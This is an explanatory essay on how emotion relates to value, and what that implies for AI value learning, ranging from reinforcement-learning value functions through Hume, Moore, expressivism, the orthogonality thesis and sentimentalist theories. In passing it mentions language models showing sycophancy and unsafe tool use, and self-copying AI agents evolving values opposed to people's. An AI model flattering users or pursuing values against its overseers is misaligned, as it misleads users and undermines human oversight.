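# Emotion and value in human decision-making, and what their relation implies for value learning

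## What emotion, reward, preference and value mean

Researchers who study emotion and value in decision-making ask how people's feelings relate to what they choose, what they care about and what is worth choosing. Philosophers have argued over this since antiquity, and psychologists and neuroscientists have studied parts of it in experiments. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have a practical reason to study it too, because a machine meant to act on people's values must find out what those values are. People in these fields use the same terms but often mean different things by them.

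A medical device company offers a hospital nurse a job that pays a third more than she earns now. She interviews, thinks about it overnight and turns the job down. When her brother asks why, she says that it felt wrong. She may mean that she felt a pang of guilt at the thought of leaving her ward. She may also have had a bad week in which everything felt wrong, or have decided by reasoning and then described her decision as a feeling. Even if her brother knew which explanation was true, he still wouldn't know whether the refusal matched what she cares about most, or whether it was wise.

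### Emotion, affect and mood

An emotion is an episode, such as fear or pride, that has an object and involves an appraisal, bodily change, a feeling and a readiness to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates these parts with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker takes the bear to be dangerous, feels something unpleasant, attends to nothing else, has a racing heart and tends to flee. The nurse's guilt, if it was guilt, had the same parts. It was about her patients, put a knot in her stomach and inclined her to stay.

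Philosophers add that each kind of emotion involves attributing a particular property to its object. When we fear something, we take it to be dangerous, and when we are angry about something, we take it to be a slight. The emotion fits if its object has that property. Her guilt about leaving the ward fits if leaving would wrong someone, but not if the hospital has a dozen good applicants for her post.

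An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event in relation to her concerns, and it gives rise to the emotion. The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how emotions start, and it also explains why one event can stir different emotions in different people. Richard Lazarus later divided appraisals into finer parts. On his account, a person feels guilt when she appraises an event as relevant to her goals, contrary to them, and involving a moral transgression for which she is to blame. A colleague who had wanted to leave nursing for years would appraise the same offer as an escape and feel relief.

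Affect is simpler than emotion. It is how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or aroused, a mental state feels, whether or not that state is part of a full emotion. Valence is the positive or negative dimension of affect. The psychologist James Russell holds that people are always in some state of affect. A mood, such as gloom or elation, lasts for a while and seems to be about nothing in particular, although some philosophers argue that it is about the world as a whole. If the nurse was just in a low mood after a bad week, a free holiday might have felt wrong to her too.

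Appraisal theorists explain emotions by the evaluations that cause them. Basic-emotion theorists, such as the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, hold that innate, evolved brain circuits produce certain emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other constructionists find no such circuits for fear or anger, and Barrett argues that people construct an emotion in the moment by applying a concept such as "fear" to raw affect.

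### Reward and the value function

"Value" can mean a value function, a preference, goodness, or a person's values. The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Reward is immediate, while the value function is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a situation. For someone with a toothache, an hour in the dentist's chair has low reward because it is unpleasant, but high value because it relieves the pain afterward.

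The agent has to learn these estimates, and one standard way is temporal-difference learning. Write V(state) for the agent's present estimate of what a situation is worth. When the agent moves on to the next situation, it compares that estimate with what it has just received plus what it now expects:

$$\text{error} = \text{reward} + V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state})$$

The difference is the prediction error. The agent then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of it, the learning rate:

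$$V(\text{state}) \leftarrow V(\text{state}) + \text{rate} \times \text{error}$$

(Many versions also discount reward that comes later. The formula here leaves that out.)

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1, no further reward follows it, and the learning rate is 0.5. The mouse hasn't yet learned that the sound predicts cheese, so V(sound) starts at 0. When the cheese arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(sound) rises to 0.5. On the next trial the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(sound) rises to 0.75. If the cheese keeps following the sound, V(sound) approaches 1 and the error approaches 0. If the experimenter instead withholds the cheese on the third trial, the error is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and V(sound) falls to 0.375.

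The term V(next state) has no effect on the error until something comes before the sound. Suppose that after the first two trials a lamp starts to light up just before the sound. The lamp brings no cheese itself, but it leads to the sound, which has a value of 0.75, so the error is 0 + 0.75 − 0 and the lamp's value rises from 0 to 0.375. In this way, value spreads backwards from the cheese to the events that predict it.

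The learning rate determines how far one surprise moves the estimate. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, compare a learner with a rate of 0.9, whose estimate depends almost entirely on the last one or two outcomes, with a learner with a rate of 0.2, whose estimate is still influenced by outcomes from many trials back.

Neuroscientists adopted these models partly because bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons track the prediction error. The calculation has no term for feeling, and a few lines of code can run it, so finding out whether an animal feels reward takes evidence beyond the definition.

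A program's designer picks the reward, a number that both trains the agent and defines its goal. De Font-Reaulx doubts that any one thing plays both roles in people. If people's goal were the innate signal that food, sex or injury triggers, love and science would only be means to more of that signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. People tend to see behaviour like that, such as compulsive scrolling, as something gone wrong. So even a complete record of the nurse's reward signals might not be a list of what she cares about.

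### Preferences, a person's values and goodness

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, either stated or shown by a choice. The nurse's refusal showed that she preferred the hospital to the company, at those salaries and in that week, but not why she did.

A person's values are the things she cares about for their own sake and would stand by on reflection, unlike passing urges. The most widely used psychological account is Shalom Schwartz's, which defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives (Schwartz 2023, *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*). Honesty is a value in this sense because it applies at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns a particular thing. Each person ranks values by priority, and the trade-off among them guides action.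 Schwartz sorts values into ten broad types, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction.

Schwartz also ties values to feeling, calling them "beliefs linked inextricably to affect" in a short blog post on the theory (Schwartz, 2022). People who value independence, for example, become aroused when something threatens it, despair when they cannot protect it and are happy when they can express it. The definition still classes values as beliefs, and it leaves open whether the feeling produces the value, follows from it or is part of it.

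The difference between preferences and values is visible in surveys. Schwartz discusses a popular four-item questionnaire that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose or fell substantially, depending on whether the country was suffering from inflation or unemployment. The new wording is unlikely to have changed people's deepest concerns. People with opposite values can also give the same answer. Someone who ranks freedom of speech first may be a tolerant liberal or an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

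John Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, proposes that people can instead find their values by noticing what feels "yummy" when they imagine it. One reader objected that they had considered and endorsed helping sick friends as a value, yet found the thought of dropping off groceries mostly annoying. Under the definition above, helping sick friends is still one of the reader's values, because a person can endorse something on reflection without enjoying the thought of it. But that definition is a choice about how to use the word "value", and it does not refute Wentworth's view of what drives people.

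Goodness is what is in fact worth wanting or doing, if anything is, regardless of what anyone wants. Axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes its task as classifying which things are good and how good they are. Wentworth uses the capitalised word "Goodness" differently, to mean the messages that people spread about what others should value. A sociologist could measure those messages, but no survey could settle what is good in the axiologist's sense unless goodness depends on what people think or feel. The nurse might act on her values by staying on the ward and still be mistaken, if she would have done far more for patients by getting better infusion pumps into hospitals.

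Because "value" has four meanings here, a bad argument can pass unnoticed. Suppose that a brain scan and a fitted learning model indicate that the hospital job had the higher value for the nurse when she chose. Someone might conclude that she valued it more, so staying accords with her values, so staying was the valuable thing to do, and a machine built to help her should discourage her from looking elsewhere. This argument moves from a value function to a preference, then to her values, and finally to goodness, and each step needs its own premise. The estimate in her brain may not have determined her choice, and the choice may have reflected a bad week rather than her values. The last step requires an ethical theory on which it is good for people to get what they value, which some philosophers have argued for.

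AI researchers often treat preferences as values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in their place. The first figure is less certain because the readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also grew from four starting papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it was bound to lean towards preferences. Even so, these papers are a central part of the field, and a large majority of them did not say what they meant by values.

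### The value learning problem

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it. The system cannot observe values directly, so it must infer them from choices, ratings, words and perhaps signs of feeling. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the task by defining, for each value, a function that scores how well each option accords with that value. A person's value system then combines the values according to their importance to that person.

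Some invented numbers show how little a single choice reveals. Let the hospital job score 0.9 on caring for others and 0.3 on income, and let the company job score 0.4 and 0.8. If the nurse takes a weighted average, with weight *w* on care and 1 − *w* on income, she prefers the hospital whenever

$$0.9w + 0.3(1-w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1-w)$$

which comes down to *w* > 0.5. Her refusal tells the system that she gives care more than half the weight, and nothing else. A nurse at 0.51, whom a slightly better offer would win over, looks exactly like a nurse at 0.99. Even this much holds only if the four scores are right and she chose by her values at all.

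More data would narrow the range, but some of the difficulty comes from the nature of the data. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that common training methods treat all human feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences while interacting with a system. Measuring how well a system satisfies expressed preferences therefore cannot show whether it respected what its users wanted or shaped them to want what it supplies.

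### Three claims about emotion and value

If emotions are tied to values, a value learner might benefit from attending to them. How much depends on the nature of the tie, and people use similar words for three different claims about it. The causal claim is that emotions help to produce people's choices and value judgements. The evidential claim is that emotions are evidence of what a person values, or of what is good. The constitutive claim, which goes further, is that values consist in emotions or in dispositions to feel them.

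Philosophers draw similar lines within sentimentalism, the family of views on which value or value judgement depends on emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes several theses: that emotions explain moral judgements, that these judgements consist in emotional responses or are about them, that moral facts have to do with those responses, and that emotions play a central part in moral justification. It calls these views "logically independent of each other". The claim that emotions influence moral judgements is weaker than the thesis that they explain them. As Kauppinen (2012) observes in *Sentimentalism*, no one denies the influence, and rationalists have traditionally regarded it as a distortion. So sentimentalists have to show that emotion is fundamental to judgement, not just an influence on it.

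We can add details to the example of the nurse's refusal so that any one of the three claims is true and the other two are false, if we take each version as typical of how people work. Suppose the interviewer sounded like a teacher who used to humiliate her, and she refused out of dread. Suppose also that her values consist of commitments she has thought through, and that the dread has no connection with them. Then emotion caused her choice, but it was neither evidence of her values nor part of them.

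Now suppose that she decided coolly, by checking the offer against those same commitments, and that judging the job was not for her then caused a pang about the company. The pang came too late to influence her decision, and it is not the same thing as her values. Her brother, who saw her wince when she mentioned the company, could still learn from it what she cares about, as a driver learns from a gauge how much fuel is in the tank.

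The constitutive claim is harder to isolate. Suppose that to value caring for patients just is to be disposed to feel pride in doing it and grief at giving it up, when rested and fully informed. The nurse has that disposition, but she is exhausted and knows little about the new job, so her present feelings are a poor guide to what she values. She refuses the job out of habit, as she refuses every offer, so no feeling produces her choice. Her values still consist in dispositions to feel. The case works only because the feelings that make up her values are ones she would have under better conditions. If values consisted in the feelings people have now, those feelings could hardly fail to be evidence of them, and the constitutive claim would imply the evidential one.

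## The separation of facts from values

Someone could know every fact about the nurse's refusal, from the activity of her dopamine neurons to the length of the queue on her ward, and still ask whether she was right to stay. Many philosophers hold that no further description of the world would answer that question. They give three arguments, one about logic, one about definition, and one about what moves people to act.

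### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the argument about logic in a single paragraph of *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then move, without warning, to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how the new relation expressed by "ought" could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

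Later philosophers turned this request into a stricter claim, Hume's Law, which says that nobody can validly deduce an "ought" from an "is". A valid deduction draws out only what its premises already contain, and descriptions contain no "ought". Suppose that the ward will be two nurses short if she leaves, and that patients will wait longer for pain relief. To conclude that she ought to stay, we have to add a premise such as that she ought not to leave patients waiting, which isn't a description. If we add instead that she promised to stay, we still need the premise that people ought to keep their promises.

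The law is hard to state exactly. "The ward is short of staff" entails "either the ward is short of staff or the nurse ought to stay", which contains an "ought". Defenders exempt trivial inferences like this one, in which any other statement could replace the part about the nurse without making the inference invalid. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* reports that it is difficult to find a version with no counterexamples.

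Hume's law, that an "ought" can't be deduced from an "is" alone, doesn't prove that values are not facts. Nobody can deduce a conclusion about infusion pumps from premises that never mention them, yet infusion pumps are part of the world. Still, Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* notes that many philosophers take the law to support the view that moral judgements express emotions and are not genuinely true or false.

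### Moore's open question

A definition could close the gap. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then anyone who showed that something was pleasant would have shown that it was good. The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, argued that every such definition fails:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some other term, such as "pleasant".
2. Then anyone who asks whether a pleasant thing is good doesn't understand the words, like someone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried.
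3. But people who understand the words perfectly well can ask that question, and they can ask it whatever term we put in place of "pleasant".
4. So "good" does not mean the same as any of these terms.

Moore applied the argument to a subtler definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. The nurse may want to be someone who wants to stay. We can still ask whether it is good that she desires to desire to stay, and this is plainly a different question from whether she desires to desire to desire to desire it. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. The same test works for other moral words. We can grant that an act maximises pleasure and still ask whether it is right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes.

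The usual reply to Moore is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People understood the word "water" before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Richard Boyd and other naturalists think investigation could similarly show that goodness is some natural property. David Lewis replied instead that a definition can be correct even if competent speakers doubt it, because they may follow it without being able to state it. His own analysis, which resembles the one Moore rejected, is that values are what we would be disposed to desire to desire under ideal conditions.

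Moore's defenders can still argue for a weaker conclusion, that perhaps calling something "good" partly commends it, as no purely descriptive word does. That would explain why the question always seems open, but it is a claim about a word and doesn't tell us what goodness is.

### The Humean theory of motivation

Hume's longer argument starts from the effect of moral opinions on conduct:

1. Moral opinions influence what people feel and do.
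2. Reason alone cannot influence what people feel or do.
3. So moral opinions do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People hold back from acts that they think unjust, and nobody would bother to teach morality if it had no effect. For the second premise, he argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, which consist in agreement or disagreement with the facts or with the relations between ideas. A passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false. Reason can still guide a passion by showing that a suitable object exists or by finding the means to reach it. In Hume's example, someone who sees a fruit at a distance and wants it may be wrong about how it tastes or how to get to it, and these are the only mistakes that reason can correct.

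The modern Humean theory of motivation still holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire, and desires cannot be true or false. On this theory, the nurse's belief that patients will wait longer moves her only because she doesn't want them to. A colleague with the same belief but no such desire could take the company's job without a mistake of fact or logic.

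Because Hume thinks reason doesn't supply moral distinctions, he attributes them to feeling. Someone who examines a wilful murder, he argues, will find motives, intentions and actions, but no vice until he looks into his "own breast" and finds disapproval there. Hume concludes that morality "is more properly felt than judg'd of". For him, disapproval is moral only when it comes from considering someone's character apart from our own interests, so hating an enemy because he stands in our way doesn't count.

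### Emotivism and expressivism

Hume also wrote that a person who calls an action vicious means only that he has a feeling of blame when he thinks about it. Taken literally, this makes a moral judgement a report of the speaker's feelings. If the nurse said that leaving would be wrong and her brother said that it wouldn't, both could be reporting their feelings accurately, and they would have nothing to disagree about.

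Twentieth-century emotivists such as A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson avoided this result by distinguishing expressing a feeling from reporting one. A football fan who boos the referee shows dislike without stating that he dislikes anyone, so his boo cannot be false. Emotivists hold that "leaving would be wrong" works in much the same way, and that people also say such things to stir the same feeling in others. The nurse and her brother then disagree as two fans do when one boos and the other cheers. Ayer was also motivated by his view that a statement about the world means something only if observation could count for or against it. Moral judgements seemed to fail that test, so he treated them as expressions of feeling instead.

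Van Roojen (2015) explains in *Expressivism* that expressivists have developed emotivism rather than rejected it. Most try to show that people are entitled to argue about morality, and even to speak of moral truth, although moral sentences express attitudes. They have also proposed that these attitudes may be something other than emotions. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1990 that a moral judgement expresses acceptance of norms, including norms about when guilt and resentment make sense. In 2003 he replaced norms with plans. A person can have a plan without feeling anything, so expressivists can keep facts and values separate while giving emotion a much smaller role than Ayer did.

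All these views face the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach raised in 1960, drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege. The problem arises in arguments such as "Murder is wrong; if murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong; so stealing is wrong." Someone who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of murder, but a person can assert the second without disapproving of murder. If the meaning of "murder is wrong" lies in the disapproval it expresses, the words seem to change their meaning between the two premises, and the argument should fail. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this shift in meaning to the one in inferring that Barclays is the shore of a river because it is a bank.

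Simon Blackburn first answered that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of murder without disapproving of stealing. Anyone who accepts the premises but not the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that she disapproves of. Van Roojen objected that "it is wrong to disapprove of murder and not of stealing" would express the same thing, so Blackburn's account would also wrongly count an argument from that sentence as valid.

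Gibbard's answer gives "murder is wrong" the same meaning wherever it occurs. He represents a sentence by the combinations of facts and plans that it leaves open. Suppose that "murder is wrong" expresses a plan to blame people for murder, and "stealing is wrong" a plan to blame them for stealing. Someone whose plans are complete blames people for both, for murder only, for stealing only, or for neither. "Murder is wrong" leaves open "both" and "murder only". "If murder is wrong, then stealing is wrong" rules out only "murder only". Together the two sentences leave open only "both", which includes blaming people for stealing, so "stealing is wrong" follows. Because the combinations include facts as well as plans, the method also handles sentences that mix facts and values, such as "murder is wrong and stealing is fun".

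Mark Schroeder objects that Gibbard assumes that such states of mind conflict in the way contradictory beliefs do, when he should explain why they do. The method also relies on complete plans, which real people don't have. Woods finds none of the objections to this kind of answer conclusive, but he adds that expressivists have barely begun to cover the range of constructions in ordinary language.

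### Two questions about value

Whether value depends on what people feel or desire is a separate question from whether a description can settle what is good, and philosophers have held every combination of answers. Hume and the emotivists separate facts from values because they tie values to feeling. On their view, a description of a murder leaves out its wrongness because the wrongness comes from the response of the person judging it. Moore separates facts from values just as firmly, but he rejects any definition of goodness in terms of feeling.

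| | No description settles what is good | A description can settle what is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Value depends on what people feel or desire** | Hume, Ayer | Lewis |
| **Value does not depend on it** | Moore | Boyd |

Hume's place in the table is open to dispute. If "vicious" just means "causes this feeling in me", then a description of the speaker's feelings settles whether something is vicious, and Hume belongs beside Lewis. Ayer's place is clearer. He claims that moral judgements express emotions. He doesn't make the constitutive claim, that values consist in emotions, because he thinks there is no property of wrongness for emotions to make up.

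### Whether fact and value are entangled

"Cruel", "rude" and "kind" seem to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". In 1958 Philippa Foot used "rude" to argue against Hume's Law. She argued that a remark is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, and that nobody can consistently accept that description and deny the rudeness. But calling a remark rude criticises it, so a description appears to entail a criticism.

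The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a reply modeled on one by R. M. Hare. If Foot's inference works, then so should the inference from "this was an overt sexual display" to "this was lewd", and from there to "this was bad in a way". But someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can accept the description without condemning the display. Foot's answer to part of this is that a dried plum is a prune even if some people refuse to call it one. That defends the step from the description to the word "lewd", but it doesn't show that the display was bad.

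Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), argued that fact and value are entangled in words like "cruel". A historian who calls an emperor cruel reports what he did and condemns him for it, and Putnam denied that we can split the word into a neutral report and a separate condemnation. John McDowell had already argued for this. If "cruel" were a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider with no sense of what people find bad about cruelty could learn the description and apply the word to all the right cases. McDowell thought this impossible. The same joke can be friendly teasing from one classmate and cruel from another, and someone who didn't see why the difference matters would struggle to classify a new case.

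Stephan Burton replies that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept may be separate even if McDowell's outsider can't predict how people will use the word. Perhaps "cruel" means roughly "bad because of some particular way of causing suffering". The definition doesn't list the ways, so an outsider who knows only that cruelty involves suffering can't tell which acts people will call cruel. If an analysis like Burton's is possible, the outsider's failure doesn't prove that description and evaluation are fused in the concept.

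Putnam also pointed out that scientists rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they decide what to believe, so establishing a fact takes judgements of value. These values help scientists choose which theory to accept. But someone who knows all the facts established this way still needs another premise to conclude that the nurse ought to stay.

Other critics reject the Humean theory of motivation. When the nurse notices that a patient is in pain and goes to him, her belief that he needs help seems enough to explain what she does. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that we can always add that she wanted to help, but that this desire may itself result from her seeing a reason to help. Humeans answer that in a deep depression she might still believe that the patient needs her but feel no inclination to get up, so something besides the belief must have moved her before. Their critics can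 reply that the belief moves her unless something blocks it, as depression does, so the example is compatible with both accounts.

### The orthogonality thesis

This dispute about motivation bears on what to expect from intelligent machines. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine a particular goal.

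Bostrom takes from Hume the claim that beliefs alone don't move anyone. This is his first answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and that these beliefs would move it to act well. He takes nothing else from Hume's moral philosophy, so someone who agrees with Moore that goodness is a real property can still accept the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might even be too alien to have anything we would call a belief or desire. He also mentions Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning.

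These answers depend on the narrow definition of intelligence. If skill at prediction and planning were enough to grasp moral truths, and if anyone who grasped them had to obey them, then many of the minds Bostrom considers possible could not exist. He can deny either condition, but the definition alone doesn't justify denying it.

Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must name a goal that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever instil in a capable agent, and must also believe that a rich and determined human society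 could not achieve that goal if it tried.

### Heylighen's case against the thesis

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to intelligence in the real world. He traces values back to the first cells. A cell must keep producing its own parts or die, so some things are good for it and others bad, and its membrane already admits food and shuts out toxins. Animals later evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Pain and fear play a similar role, as do beliefs and social norms in humans. Heylighen describes how organisms came to value things, but by Hume's Law, it doesn't follow that whatever helps them survive is good.

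Language models don't maintain themselves in this way, so Heylighen credits them only with "acquired preferences". They pick these up along with knowledge, because the people who wrote their training texts expressed both at once. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will typically write that it is wrong. Heylighen argues that a model asked for an efficient paperclip factory won't suggest human bodies as raw material.

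Heylighen's boldest argument is that values determine what an intelligent system ignores. If a model chose among 10,000 words at each step of a 500-word answer, it would have 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many for any computer to evaluate, so an intelligent system must ignore almost everything. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and every other possible obstacle, and it would never finish.

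The argument from training texts describes only present systems, while the orthogonality thesis is about possible ones. Language models reflect human values because people trained them on human writing and rated their answers. Other texts and ratings would produce other preferences. Heylighen himself warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and the thesis allows for intelligent agents with such values. He also stresses that neither organisms nor language models have a single formula for their preferences, but Armstrong's defence covers agents without one, including humans and neural networks.

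The relevance argument is more serious, because it would limit which minds are possible. It shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to recognise promising steps without checking every alternative, but a value function can do that for a single goal. Heylighen puts the number of possible move sequences in a chess game at about 4 × 10⁸⁸. Chess programs that beat every human champion examine only a tiny fraction of them, because they rely on estimates of how good each position is for winning. Those estimates take no account of fairness or human life. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world and that an agent in the open world needs many more estimates. He would still have to show that they must include human moral values, and his evidence for that is how present language models behave.

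Even that evidence is ambiguous, because a model can complete the sentence about killing correctly just by predicting what people write. Hume observed that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that language models have become far more capable in three years, but sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unsafe use of tools persist. These faults may, however, come from flawed training rather than from a goal of the model's own.

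Heylighen's account does count against another of Bostrom's claims, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human-like values. Bostrom wrote that in 2012, before anyone had trained a large language model. Developers have since built systems that use words like "cruel" much as people do, without first defining cruelty for them. It would probably take extra work to build an equally capable system whose only goal was making paperclips.

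## Philosophical accounts that ground value in emotion

Hume argued that beliefs alone never move anyone. If so, something other than reason must supply people's ends, and Hume thought that feeling does. He supported this with a chain of questions that Kauppinen quotes in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*. A man says that he exercises to stay healthy. He wants health so that he can work, he works to earn money, and he wants money for the pleasure it brings. Hume says it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Reasons can't go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account, because it agrees with human feeling.

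The questions probably have to stop somewhere, but Moore could accept that and say they stop when the man recognises that pleasure is good. Even if they stop at feelings, people's feelings differ, so Hume still has to explain whose feelings count.

### The spectators of Hume and Adam Smith

Hume's explanation relies on sympathy, his term for the tendency to pick up what other people feel. People approve of a trait when they sympathise with those who benefit from it. In the third book of the *Treatise* (reproduced by Hume Texts Online), he observes that the inventors of justice, allegiance and good manners acted mainly in their own interest. Yet we approve of just people in distant countries and past ages, who can do nothing for us. Hume adds that because we sympathise more with our families than with strangers, moral judgement requires a steady, general point of view, from which we consider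 how someone's character affects the people around them.

Adam Smith gave a different account of sympathy in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). An onlooker imagines himself in another person's situation, compares what he would feel with what that person shows, and approves if the two match. A patient's fury at a two-minute wait seems excessive because an onlooker who imagines the wait can't share it. But onlookers' feelings can conflict, so Smith moved from actual impartial spectators to an ideal one. People develop this ideal inductively, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator*.

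That method can fail when nearly everyone shares a prejudice. Suppose a town despises unmarried mothers. If people form their idea of the spectator by generalising from the townspeople's reactions, their spectator will probably despise the mothers too. A defender of Smith could stipulate that the spectator is fair and compassionate, but then fairness and compassion must already be good, so his approval can't be what makes them good. A better reply may be that knowledge and impartiality would gradually remove the prejudice, which depends on never imagining the mothers' situation. That is a prediction about psychology, and it may be true of only some prejudices.

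AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) interprets Smith's theory as a modest "ideal observer" theory, which specifies hypothetical conditions that guarantee someone's responses are reliable. The impartial spectator's feelings are evidence of goodness if he approves of acts because they are already right, but they constitute goodness if acts are right because he approves of them. Either way, the theory does not concern what the nurse herself cares about, and her pang of guilt counts for little until she has looked at her situation as an outsider would.

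Kauppinen's *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* uses the same tradition to explain what makes an attitude moral. On his view, moral attitudes characteristically result from sympathising impartially with the people an act or trait affects. He grants that people don't always reach moral judgements this way. For example, someone who condemns tax fraud in half a second probably hasn't sympathised with anyone. Kauppinen's view is about moral judgements, so it leaves open whether the things people condemn are bad.

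### Prinz and the actual observer

Jesse Prinz makes wrongness relative to actual observers rather than to an ideal spectator. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he holds that for an act to be wrong relative to an observer is for it to be disposed to arouse that observer's disapproval. By disapproval he means a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger at others who do the act and guilt at doing it oneself. A tax adviser can therefore judge that fraud is wrong while feeling nothing, as long as she has this disposition.

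Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out Prinz's argument that moral judgements consist in emotional responses. Prinz infers this from the claim that emotional responses are necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, which he supports with psychological studies. The inference is weak even if the studies are right. Emotion and moral judgement could always occur together because one causes the other, without being the same thing.

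A slaveholder who is not disposed to disapprove of slavery is a hard case for Prinz's account of wrongness. The account implies that slavery is wrong relative to an abolitionist but not relative to him, and that neither of them is mistaken. Prinz accepts this relativism, so his critics need a reason to think that the slaveholder was mistaken as well as cruel. Still, most people are more confident that he was mistaken than they are of any theory of wrongness.

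Prinz makes the constitutive claim about the moral part of goodness. But because he ties wrongness to each observer's dispositions, what is wrong relative to the nurse is nearly the same as what her own moral values condemn.

### Fitting attitudes

People can also reject their own emotional dispositions. In Scarantino's (2016) interview *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, Justin D'Arms describes a teenager who has become convinced that being gay is no worse than being straight, but who still feels deeply ashamed because his family and society condemn it. When he says that being gay isn't shameful, he means that it is nothing to be ashamed of, whatever he or anyone else tends to feel. If "shameful" meant "disposed to arouse shame in me" or "disposed to arouse shame in people around here", his claim would be false.

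According to the fitting-attitude analysis, something is shameful if and only if it is fitting to be ashamed of it, and it is shameful because the shame is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that an attitude is fitting when its object merits it. Philosophers have defined "admirable", "funny" and "good" in the same way.

*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces the analysis back at least to Franz Brentano, who in 1889 defined the good as what people can correctly love. John McDowell argued in 1985 that a virtue must merit our approval, whereas a thing need only cause a certain experience to be red. David Wiggins added in 1987 that what is fitting depends on the responses human beings actually tend to have, so there may be no point in urging someone with quite different tendencies to share ours.

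D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson apply the analysis to values tied to emotions they think people in every culture feel, such as shame, fear, disgust and amusement. Their most surprising example is danger, because it looks like a plain fact about the world. Two parents can agree about the probability and severity of concussion from heading a football and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms says they disagree about whether the risk merits fear. An alien without emotions would understand harms and probabilities but would wonder why people draw a line at some point on a continuous scale of risk.

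The fitting-attitude analysis is related to the constitutive claim but is not strictly a version of it. It says that value consists in an emotion being fitting, not in the emotion or the disposition to feel it. It concerns goodness, including particular ways of being good or bad. The teenager's shame may be poor evidence of what is shameful, and since he rejects it on reflection, it may be poor evidence of his values too.

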